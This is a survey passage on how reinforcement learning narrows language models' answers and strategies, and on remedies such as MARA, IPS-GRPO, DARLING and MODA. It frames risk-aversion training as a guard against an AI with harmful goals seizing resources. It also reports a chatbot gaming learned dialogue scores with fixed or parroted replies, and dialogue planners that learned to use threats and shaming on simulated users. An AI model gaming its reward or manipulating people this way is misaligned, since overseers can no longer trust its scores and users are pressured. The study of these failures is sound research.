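Some researchers want AI systems to be cautious about money and other resources, because they think a system with harmful goals would then choose a modest, likely payment for cooperating with people over a small chance of seizing far more. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to be cautious with small sums is also cautious with large ones. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes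 of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

| Training | Safe choice at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None of the added training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

Much of the learned caution carried over, although even the best versions took the risky option about a third of the time. Before this training, Qwen3-8B did not choose cautiously in these gambles, even though Alibaba had already tuned it to act as an assistant. Ordinary tuning therefore does not always produce the risk aversion that Ouyang and colleagues found in Mistral.

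Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil the same attitude by describing it in words. Both teams aimed for an agent that values $x$ dollars according to

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average value is $-(0.5e^{-1} + 0.5)$, or about −0.684. A guaranteed $38 has the same value. The agent should therefore choose a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip, but choose the coin flip over a guaranteed $5.

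The formula makes the target agent extremely cautious when the stakes are high. One test question offered an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise. The first option gains about $14,000 on average and the second about $679,000. The target agent takes the first because it has the smaller chance of a loss and the formula gives the extra winnings almost no value. A person seeking investment advice would rarely want such caution, but the training also made the Gemma models somewhat more cautious in choices about a user's money.

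Dhoot and colleagues gave a frozen copy of each model a first-person description of a risk-averse character. They then trained another copy, without the description, to match the first copy's probabilities on open-ended decisions. The method worked, though unevenly, on two Qwen models and two Gemma models. When the test questions had a different format, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. For Gemma, training directly on gambles worked as well or better.

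The researchers had specified exactly how much caution they wanted, but as a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The description also included instructions not to be timid and to accept plainly good bets, but the larger Gemma model answered without calculating, and it was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

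## When the approach repeats although the words differ

A model can repeat the same approach, such as a refusal, a hedge or a small bet, in new words each time. Word counts don't detect this repetition. Embeddings can miss it too, because replies about two different problems differ in meaning even if both offer sympathy and then advice. Some researchers therefore classify what each response does and measure how often that changes.

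### Replies that please a learned score

*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in six automatic scores for conversation. Each score comes from a model that reads a dialogue and rates a proposed reply. The researchers trained Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, to raise one score at a time, with no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. They ran each combination of score and dataset ten times and examined the highest-scoring run.

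In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot ended up giving one fixed reply whatever the user said. One of these replies, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", scored 0.985, while human-written replies averaged 0.898. In three combinations, the chatbot repeated the user's words, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In the other two, it used a template that it filled in with words from the conversation.

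The parroted replies differ from one another as much as the users' messages do. They would therefore score as varied in wording and meaning on measures of across-input diversity, even though the chatbot did the same thing every time.

Picking the best of ten runs shows which outcomes a score allows, but not how often training reaches them. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward for improbable text, would also have ruled out some of the results. For example, one score gave 0.813 to a string of swearwords and exclamation marks, compared with 0.0024 for human replies, but the penalty would have greatly reduced the string's reward. It would have less effect on another fixed reply, "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?", because any chatbot might plausibly produce it.

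### The same supportive moves in new words

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated strategies in emotional support. They took a list of ten supportive moves from psychology, including advice, questions, paraphrasing and validating the person's feelings, and trained a classifier to detect each one. They then measured how often a move in one reply appeared again in the next.

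In 322 real conversations, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeated their conversational tactics 50% to 56% of the time. Human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations did so 27% of the time. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies but asked questions less often than people did. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, did not detect the difference in repetition, because consecutive replies scored almost the same for models (0.86) and people (0.87).

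The two sets of conversations are not perfectly comparable. People who write to a chatbot may want advice several times in a row, and a long reply has room for more moves, some of which will recur by chance. As a partial check, Zhan and colleagues also measured how often a move appeared when the previous reply had not contained it. Whether the previous reply contained the move made little difference in human replies but a large difference in the models' replies.

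Repetition may also put users off. In 69 of the conversations, users rated how willing they were to use the system again, and they tended to be less willing the more it repeated its moves (a correlation of −0.29). The correlations with three other ratings, such as how engaged the users felt, were weaker and could be due to chance.

As a remedy, the researchers developed MINT, which trains a model with GRPO on a reward for empathy plus a reward for changing moves between replies. If $m_t(k)$ is the share of move $k$ in the current reply, the second reward is

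$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_t(k)\,\log\frac{m_t(k)}{m_{t-1}(k)}$$

This is the KL divergence between the mix of moves in the current reply and the mix in the previous one. MINT adds a small constant to each count, so that no share is zero, and caps the result at 5. If a reply contains two sentences of validation and two of advice, a second reply with the same mix scores zero, even if every word is new, but one with two questions and two paraphrases scores about 2.4.

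The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, the larger of the two models that Zhan and colleagues trained. A language model rated empathy on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Source of replies | Empathy | Moves per reply (out of 10) | Moves repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 2.90 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Model told to be empathic | 3.75 | 4.7 | 57% |
| Trained on the empathy reward alone | 4.62 | 6.6 | 67% |
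| Same, with a bonus for token entropy | 4.58 | 5.6 | 57% |
| MINT | 4.67 | 4.7 | 42% |

The empathy reward came from a reward model trained on more than 36,000 comparisons of counselling replies, so the third row is close to ordinary RLHF. Repetition rose, but length may explain the increase. The average reply grew from 75 to 205 words and contained 6.6 of the ten moves. At that rate, about two thirds of the moves would recur even if the model chose them at random each time. MINT's improvement is more convincing because its replies contained as many moves as those of the untrained model. With the bonus for token entropy, repetition stayed at its level before training.

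MINT raised the empathy score by 25% on average across both models, but repetition stayed at 51% on the smaller one. The judge also rated the human supporters below every version of the model, so its scores may partly reflect a bias toward long, warm replies. Each test reply continued a conversation that other people had already had, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained with MINT would keep varying its moves in a live conversation.

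### Strategies that work on a simulated user

A *dialogue planner* chooses the next move in a conversation, such as asking a question or making a counter-offer, and a language model puts it into words. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners on haggling over a price, supporting someone in distress and asking for a charity donation. One language model played the user and another judged whether the conversation had succeeded.

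The two planners that relied most on reinforcement learning came to favour a few strategies. In the donation task, with GPT-4.1 in the simulated roles, the entropy of one planner's choices was 0.26, compared with 2.08 when GPT-4.1 picked a strategy itself. The planners that searched ahead during the conversation chose more varied strategies, though their results were mixed.

The planners developed this preference mostly by learning what worked on a particular simulated user, which determined what the judge saw when it assigned the reward. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, a Llama model and a Qwen model as planner, simulated user and judge in all 27 combinations, and compared the planners' choices on a scale where 1 means identical. In the haggling task, the similarity stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 when they replaced the judge or the model behind the planner, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 when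 they replaced the simulated user. Giving the simulated users a range of personalities did not make the planners' choices more balanced.

When the researchers added threats, shaming and other improper tactics to the available moves, two planners used them more and more over ten rounds of training, and the planners' measured success often rose too. In one example, a buyer warned that the seller might have to pay movers to take away an unsold sofa, and the simulated seller came down from $550 to $420, though a real seller might have ended the conversation.

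### Reasoning that hardly depends on the prompt

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can become formulaic too. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to solve puzzles, shop on a website or write code. They found that a model's reasoning could still vary across attempts at the same prompt while becoming nearly interchangeable between different prompts, which they call *template collapse*. The paper's conference summary compares this to a student who memorises one essay structure and uses it for every question.

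Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the reasoning, then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the reasoning over all prompts. The *conditional entropy* $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy for a single prompt, or per-input diversity. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about which prompt produced it.

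Suppose a model faces two puzzles equally often. In one version, it chooses at random among the same four general-purpose plans for both puzzles. The conditional entropy is log 4, or 1.39, and the mutual information is zero. In another version, it chooses at random between two plans that suit the first puzzle, or between two others that suit the second. The conditional entropy and the mutual information are then both 0.69. The two quantities add up to 1.39 in both versions. Developers who monitor entropy usually track the conditional part, so they would judge the first version better, although its choice of plan doesn't depend on the puzzle.

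Mutual information is hard to compute for long texts, so the researchers estimate it with a matching test. They calculate how probable the model's reasoning for one prompt would be under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, it should usually be most probable under its own. If the model reuses the same templates regardless of the prompt, the test identifies the right prompt no more often than chance, which is 1.6% in a batch of 64.

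In training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure correlated with success at 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. It is therefore a better warning sign than entropy, but still a rough one.

The proposed cause is that rewards differ too little between attempts at the same puzzle. When the rewards are nearly equal, all the advantages are close to zero, and so is the part of the update that comes from the reward. Wang and colleagues prove that this part can be no larger than a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus do not shrink in the same way, so they dominate the update on such prompts. An entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it is related to the puzzle. The explanation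 fits the KL penalty less well, because that penalty pulls the model towards what the reference model would write for the particular prompt.

The remedy filters the prompts before each update:

1. The model makes several attempts at each prompt.
2. The program calculates the variance of the rewards for each prompt and ranks the prompts by it.
3. It keeps prompts from the top of the ranking until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%.
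4. It updates the model on those prompts only.

For example, if four prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.6 and 0.4, the filter keeps the first two. Filtering raised the average success rate for all 11 combinations of model, algorithm and input type. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO, the average over four tasks rose from 67.6% to 74.5%. The filter lowered success on some individual tasks, notably those where the prompts all had similar variances.

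To test the explanation more directly, the researchers ranked the prompts for a box-pushing puzzle by variance and trained four copies of the model, each on a different quarter. The copy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of the test puzzles, and the one trained on the lowest solved 11.0%. Mutual information fell steadily from the highest quarter to the lowest. Entropy showed no such pattern, and its second-highest value was in the lowest quarter. But success does not always require higher mutual information. When the researchers kept every prompt and used only the best and worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% although mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

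### Whether training makes some problems unsolvable

In mathematics and programming, losing an approach can mean losing the ability to solve a problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts. On maths, code and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before this training than after it.

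A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 32 attempts per problem, the base model's pass@k is 97% and the trained model's is 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new ones. The base model could also solve almost every contest problem that the trained model solved. They checked two of these problems and found that the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k.

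Because entropy usually falls during such training, the researchers raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so lower entropy was only part of the cause. In another test, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. This is contrary to the penalty's purpose, as was Kirk and colleagues' result with summaries.

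Critics object that pass@k can reward luck. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, and disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion on that basis. But guessing cannot explain the same crossover in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems and the trained model to 23 of 25.

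*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding a model for correct answers does not in general make its written reasoning have more effect on the answer, or make the reasoning complete enough for a reader to check the answer. On some tasks the reasoning became too vague to show how the model had reached its answer, which resembles template collapse.

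*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that improving a model's existing skills can be enough for it to solve new problems. If a solution needs 40 correct steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight, without having learned any new kind of step.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

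$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions the model samples most. The researchers call this *overtraining*. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, passes 5 to 20 through the training data raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

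During the same run, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chance could explain some of the gains, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The team's other experiment is stronger evidence. They trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, so every update lowered the probability of a wrong answer and none reinforced a solution the model already favoured. Pass@256 on difficult tests then rose above the base model's. The fall that Yue and colleagues measured therefore depends at least partly on which problems the model practises repeatedly in training, and does not prove that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve. These experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

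### Counting different correct solutions

Pass@k records whether any of k answers is correct, so it cannot show whether a model has one way of solving a problem or several. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces ModeBench, a set of tasks with several valid solutions each. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is, so a reworded answer does not count as a new one.

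Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, or $1 - \sum_c q_c^2$, where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. This is one minus the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues used, but computed only over correct answers. If a model spreads its answers evenly over six valid colourings, the measure is 0.83. If it gives one valid colouring 95% of the time and a second one 5% of the time, the measure is about 0.1.

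The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five kinds of task, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way, depending on the algorithm.

Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were almost always correct but averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all 128 networks in one set correctly on every attempt, yet eight attempts at a network produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts missed most of the known solutions to many problems. These models went through many kinds of training, so the results do not show which stage caused the repetition. The repetition does not harm a user who needs only one valid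 colouring, but it matters when circumstances rule out the usual solution or when a request has more than one meaning.

*EliteReplay* (2026) tested the second situation with questions that a model must turn into database queries. On ambiguous questions, the base model covered the possible interpretations more often than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did. Those models often used a single approach for nearly all their correct answers, sometimes one the base model had rarely used. So although training tends to favor the more common of two equally rewarded answers, it sometimes favors the rarer one, perhaps because of luck in the early samples or because of what the model learned from other questions.

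*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* defines a strategy as a group of correct solutions that are closely linked in training, so that an update on one also affects the others. On a set of maths problems, these groups largely matched the methods that a person would recognise. The definition suggests why an approach can take over while the wording stays varied. If rewarding one algebraic solution also makes other, differently worded algebraic solutions more likely, algebra can displace diagrams.

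### What carries over to human feedback

When a model is trained with an automatic check, every correct solution earns the same reward, so human preferences can't explain why one solution displaces the rest. RLHF uses the same kind of update, so it could narrow a model's approaches even if raters didn't prefer familiar answers. Removing typicality bias from the data would therefore not fully solve the problem.

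The size of the effect does not carry over to RLHF, because RLHF has fewer tied rewards and usually keeps a KL penalty. A reward model is more like the conversation scores that Deriu and colleagues exploited, since both are learned and can favour something that works for almost any prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a milder case of this in reward models, which preferred lists and vague claims.

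There is little direct evidence that human preferences narrow a model's strategies. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had gone through RLHF when they repeated their supportive moves, but Zhan and colleagues did not test the same models without it. They did compare replies before and after their own training on the empathy reward, but the replies also became much longer. A clearer test would classify the moves in a model's replies before and after RLHF, with reply length held fixed.

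## Trials of changed training

Each explanation for the loss of variety suggests a way to prevent it. If the objective favours one answer, a different objective should spread probability over more answers. If the rewards or the example responses are too narrow, broader ones should help. Trials of these remedies also test the explanations, although a remedy can succeed for a reason its designers did not expect.

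### Equal rewards for good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues derived MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) from their formula for the best policy. It leaves the training algorithm alone and changes only the rewards:

1. The developer sets a threshold that separates good responses from the rest.
2. Among the good responses in a batch, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most probable. This is the anchor, $z$.
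3. Every good response $y$ gets the new reward $r(x,z) + \beta\,[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$.
4. Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards, and training goes on as usual.

For example, the reference model might solve a maths problem with algebra 45% of the time and with a diagram 5% of the time. MARA uses the algebraic solution as the anchor and keeps its reward at 1. With β at 0.1, it raises the diagram's reward to 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22. The best policy then uses each method half the time, instead of using algebra nine times as often as a diagram, as it did under the ordinary rewards.

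The KL penalty subtracts $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ from a response's reward and adds $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. MARA's bonus cancels the added term, which leaves an entropy bonus that applies only among good responses. But MARA does not distinguish between them by quality. If the threshold is 2 and the anchor scores 2.1, MARA also gives a joke that scored 3 a base reward of 2.1, so training does not push the policy from good jokes towards excellent ones.

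In the test where a small Qwen model had to pick 1 or 2 at random, nearly every ordinary training run settled on a single number. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still formatted their answers correctly. MARA changed only the rewards, so a different training target can prevent a collapse even when the ordinary objective does not fully explain the collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on real chat requests, with a reward model trained on preference comparisons. They set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. The table compares MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar policy-gradient method. The quality scores come from a second reward model that was not used in training.

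| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Quality | Different answers | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 4.0 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

This is a weak test of the remedy, because ordinary training had barely reduced the number of different answers. The standard errors on that number are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a clear difference. Neither version restored the lost embedding distance, possibly because the reference model assigns probability to exact strings. A familiar pun in unusual words therefore gets the same kind of bonus as a new joke. Longer responses get it too, since every extra token lowers their probability.

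GX-Chen and colleagues' third trial used a model that designs drug molecules. MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but its molecules covered about the same range of structures.

### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* introduces IPS-GRPO, which targets a different cause. Training reinforces common answers more because the policy samples them more often. IPS-GRPO corrects for this by dividing each reward by the answer's share of the sampled group, then runs GRPO as usual.

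Suppose a group of eight coffee jokes contains five tellings of the pun, two of the one-liner and one failed joke. The pun's share is 5/8, so its reward of 1 becomes 1.6. The one-liner's share is 2/8, so its reward becomes 4. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual. The last two columns show the total advantage for each joke across all its appearances.

| Joke | Times drawn | Reward | Scaled reward | Total advantage, GRPO | Total advantage, IPS-GRPO |
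|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | 5 | 1 | 1.6 | +1.9 | −1.6 |
| One-liner | 2 | 1 | 4 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Failed joke | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.6 | −1.6 |

GRPO pushes the pun's probability up more than twice as hard as the one-liner's. IPS-GRPO pushes the pun's probability down, even though it is a good joke, because it makes up more than its share of the group. If a later group has four copies of each joke and no failures, both scaled rewards are 2, every advantage is zero, and the policy does not change. In general, each answer's probability settles in proportion to its reward.

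Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid answers each. They counted how many of those answers the trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit experimental data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 10% | 61% |

All valid answers to a puzzle are equally good, so the gains support the idea that frequency drives the collapse. They do not prove it, because IPS-GRPO also changes the target distribution of training.

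The method depends on a rough estimate of each answer's probability. An answer that appears once in eight draws has an estimated share of 12.5%, whether its true probability is 1% or 20%, and its reward is multiplied by eight. To limit such large increases in reward, the researchers set a minimum for the estimated share. On the causal puzzles, groups of eight recovered 27.5% of the valid answers without an effective minimum and 42% with a minimum of 20%. Groups of four recovered only 18%. The 44% in the table, from groups of 16 with the same minimum, was the best result of the settings they tried, and doubling the group size to 32 reduced it to 26%.

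The method can't help an answer that doesn't appear in the group. If the one-liner's probability is 5%, a group of eight won't include it 66% of the time. The method also restores variety only among answers that the program counts as different. In the grid experiment, the agent kept visiting both goals but settled on a few routes to each.

IPS-GRPO's gains on molecules look larger than MARA's but are harder to trust. On one task, the standard method found one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while IPS-GRPO found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues ran the standard method on a task of the same name, and it found its first hundred good molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The two teams' set-ups must have differed, and a weak baseline may account for much of IPS-GRPO's gain.

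Sinha and colleagues did not test a reward learned from human preferences, which would raise two problems. First, eight free-form replies are usually eight different strings. Each then has a share of 1/8, so every reward is multiplied by eight, and GRPO's own rescaling cancels the change. The developer therefore needs some way to decide which replies count as the same. Second, the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to rewards of 3 and 1 would leave the predicted preferences unchanged but move the resulting split from 75–25 to 54–46.

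### Entropy bonuses and other penalties

An entropy bonus is the simplest change to the objective, and the usual penalty already contains one. Juneja and colleagues write it out as

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method by Slocum and colleagues that gives separate weights to two terms in preference training. One term rewards variety, and the other rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Developers can therefore put more weight on variety without changing the pull towards the reference model. The survey reports that the method preserved diversity without lowering overall quality.

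Other trials of entropy bonuses had less encouraging results. Sinha and colleagues gave every method an entropy bonus in a second grid task, which had four equally good regions. GRPO still put most of its probability on one region, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. In the trial of MINT on supportive conversations, a bonus for token entropy only kept repetition at its earlier level. Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Rewarding the Rare*, attribute such failures to applying the bonus to single tokens, which lets a model earn it by varying its wording. They propose rewarding whole solutions that are unusual instead.

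Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace the KL penalty in *The Choice of Divergence*, where they treat the loss of variety as a kind of forgetting. In their method, DPH-RL, the model first answers each training question eight times. Questions it gets right at least six or seven times count as mastered, and the program stores correct answers to them. During training, a forward KL term keeps the stored answers probable, while the harder questions have no penalty. In effect, the model receives supervised fine-tuning on its own earlier answers while it learns from rewards on the harder questions. A variant uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the original model and the one being trained symmetrically.

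The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. Before training, it solved 75.0% of test questions within 16 attempts. That fell to 67.7% with GRPO, 71.8% with the usual KL penalty and 71.6% with the forward KL version of DPH-RL, so the direction of the penalty made almost no difference. But on a second set of databases, which the model had not trained on, it solved 80.6% with the usual penalty and 85.7% with forward KL. On maths problems, which were also not part of the training, the model did worse with the usual penalty than with no penalty. Rehearsal therefore seems to protect skills that the training does not exercise.

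More rehearsal preserved more variety but lowered accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen-Shannon version to every question, the model solved 76.6% within 16 attempts, more than before training. But its single most likely answer was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% when it rehearsed only the questions it had mastered.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a remedy called DMPO, which gives each sampled answer in a group a target probability based on its reward. It then adds to the GRPO loss the squared difference between these targets and the policy's own probabilities within the group. On hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and it gained about 2% on maths. These results fit the claim that the model explored more, but they do not measure variety directly.

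These trials use forward KL for different purposes, which is why their results seem to conflict:

- As a penalty for leaving the reference model, it keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, as GX-Chen and colleagues proved.
- As a way to fit the policy to a target based on reward, it can even the answers out. DMPO approximates this. IPS-GRPO does much the same, because its average update raises $\sum_o r(o) \log p(o)$ over the possible answers $o$, which is how one fits a distribution to rewards by forward KL.
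- As rehearsal in DPH-RL, it can preserve what the model could already do, but gives it no reason to widen its range.

The conclusion also depends on whether the model can match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues assume that it can, so either direction of KL divergence leads to the same distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that cannot match the target exactly. For these models, reverse KL favours concentrating on a safe part of the target, while forward KL could in principle avoid this by rewarding coverage. The paper adds that the usual method cannot aim directly at a target containing only valid answers, because the reverse KL divergence is infinite if the policy gives any invalid answer a nonzero probability. In practice, *SAGE* (2026) notes, removing or replacing the KL penalty often makes training unstable and can lower accuracy on the first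 attempt.

### Paying for variety

A more direct approach is to reward responses for being different. A bonus for difference alone would encourage nonsense, so each method needs a rule that withholds the bonus from bad responses.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) takes variety into account when choosing training pairs for DPO. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward threshold divides them into a good set and a bad set. The method then uses the most unusual good response as the chosen one and the least unusual bad response as the rejected one. If the model writes eight jokes about coffee, the method might choose the only good one-liner over three slightly better puns, and reject the most ordinary of the bad jokes. A strange, bad joke can never be chosen, but it is also unlikely to be used as the rejected response, so training may do little to discourage jokes like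 it.

DARLING, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards each answer by multiplying its quality score by its diversity score. A wrong answer to a maths problem has a quality of zero, so it earns nothing, however original it is. On competition maths with a 4-billion-parameter model, DARLING solved 3.5 percentage points more problems than GRPO on the first attempt and 7.6 points more within 128 attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. These results suggest that variety need not reduce accuracy, at least where a program can check the answer. When quality is a matter of degree, multiplying the scores gives less protection against rewarding weak but unusual answers. A mediocre joke with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.9 earns 0.45, while a very good joke with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.4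 earns 0.36.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a study from September 2026, introduced MODA, which asks one model to play several parts. Six copies of each request begin with an instruction such as "You are role 3", and the roles have no other description. The model answers once in each role, and each response's reward has four parts:

- A quality reward rises with the score from a reward model trained on preference comparisons, but levels off once a response is well above the threshold.
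- A gate decides whether the response can earn anything for variety. The threshold is $s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$, where the three scores are the lowest, highest and average among five responses from the original model.
- A variety reward equals half of one minus the similarity between the response's embedding and that of its nearest neighbour among the other five. Using the nearest neighbour prevents one eccentric answer from making the whole group look varied.
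- Penalties discourage long responses, switches of language and mentions of the role number.

A response can pass the gate and earn the variety reward even if it scores below the original model's average. For example, if the original model's five responses score 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, their average is 2, but with α at 0.5 the threshold is only 1.5.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 requests, a fifth of them open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. They also trained versions with the two earlier methods. The table shows results for answers given without written reasoning. The first three columns show variety on Infinity-Chat requests the models had not seen, and the last shows average accuracy on seven standard tests.

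| Training | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Classifier's diversity score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 0.13 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original training data | 0.19 | 2.2 | 0.42 | 62.7% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 0.27 | 2.9 | 0.41 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.48 | 4.4 | 0.47 | 73.2% |

MODA's lead is largest on measures close to what it trained on. Its variety reward is an embedding distance, and its gain was only 18% on the classifier, which learned from judgements of whether one text follows from another. More than four fifths of the accuracy gain came from two of the seven tests, and both of the other methods also improved on those two, so variety probably contributed little to it.

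With written reasoning switched on, the average embedding distance rose to 0.91, which looks too high. This equals a similarity of about 0.09, and Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. This suggests that many of MODA's answers had little to do with the question, although the two studies used different embedding models. On NoveltyBench, the quality score of the varied answers fell from 4.9 to 3.4 in this setting. The researchers did not report quality scores for the Infinity-Chat answers, only accuracy on the standard tests. MODA also added little variety on a task that asked for ideas for future scientific papers. An earlier workshop version of *Forty Shades of Blue* reported a 29% gain in embedding distance, compared with 265% for Qwen3-8B in the later version.

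The most informative trials removed parts of the reward. When the researchers rewarded quality alone, the answers became less varied than those of the untrained model given the same six roles. This is direct evidence that a reward learned from preferences narrows a model's answers when nothing counteracts it. When they rewarded variety alone, the answers were the most varied of all, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding the two rewards without a gate either increased variety slightly or increased it greatly but reduced accuracy, depending on the weights.

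MODA lets developers ask for variety only where they want it. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary reply, which suits questions with one right answer.

### Keeping the range of the original text

None of the methods so far deals with narrow examples in supervised fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 with *annotation-anchored training*, which separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. If $z$ is a short description of the content, the probability of a response is

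$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

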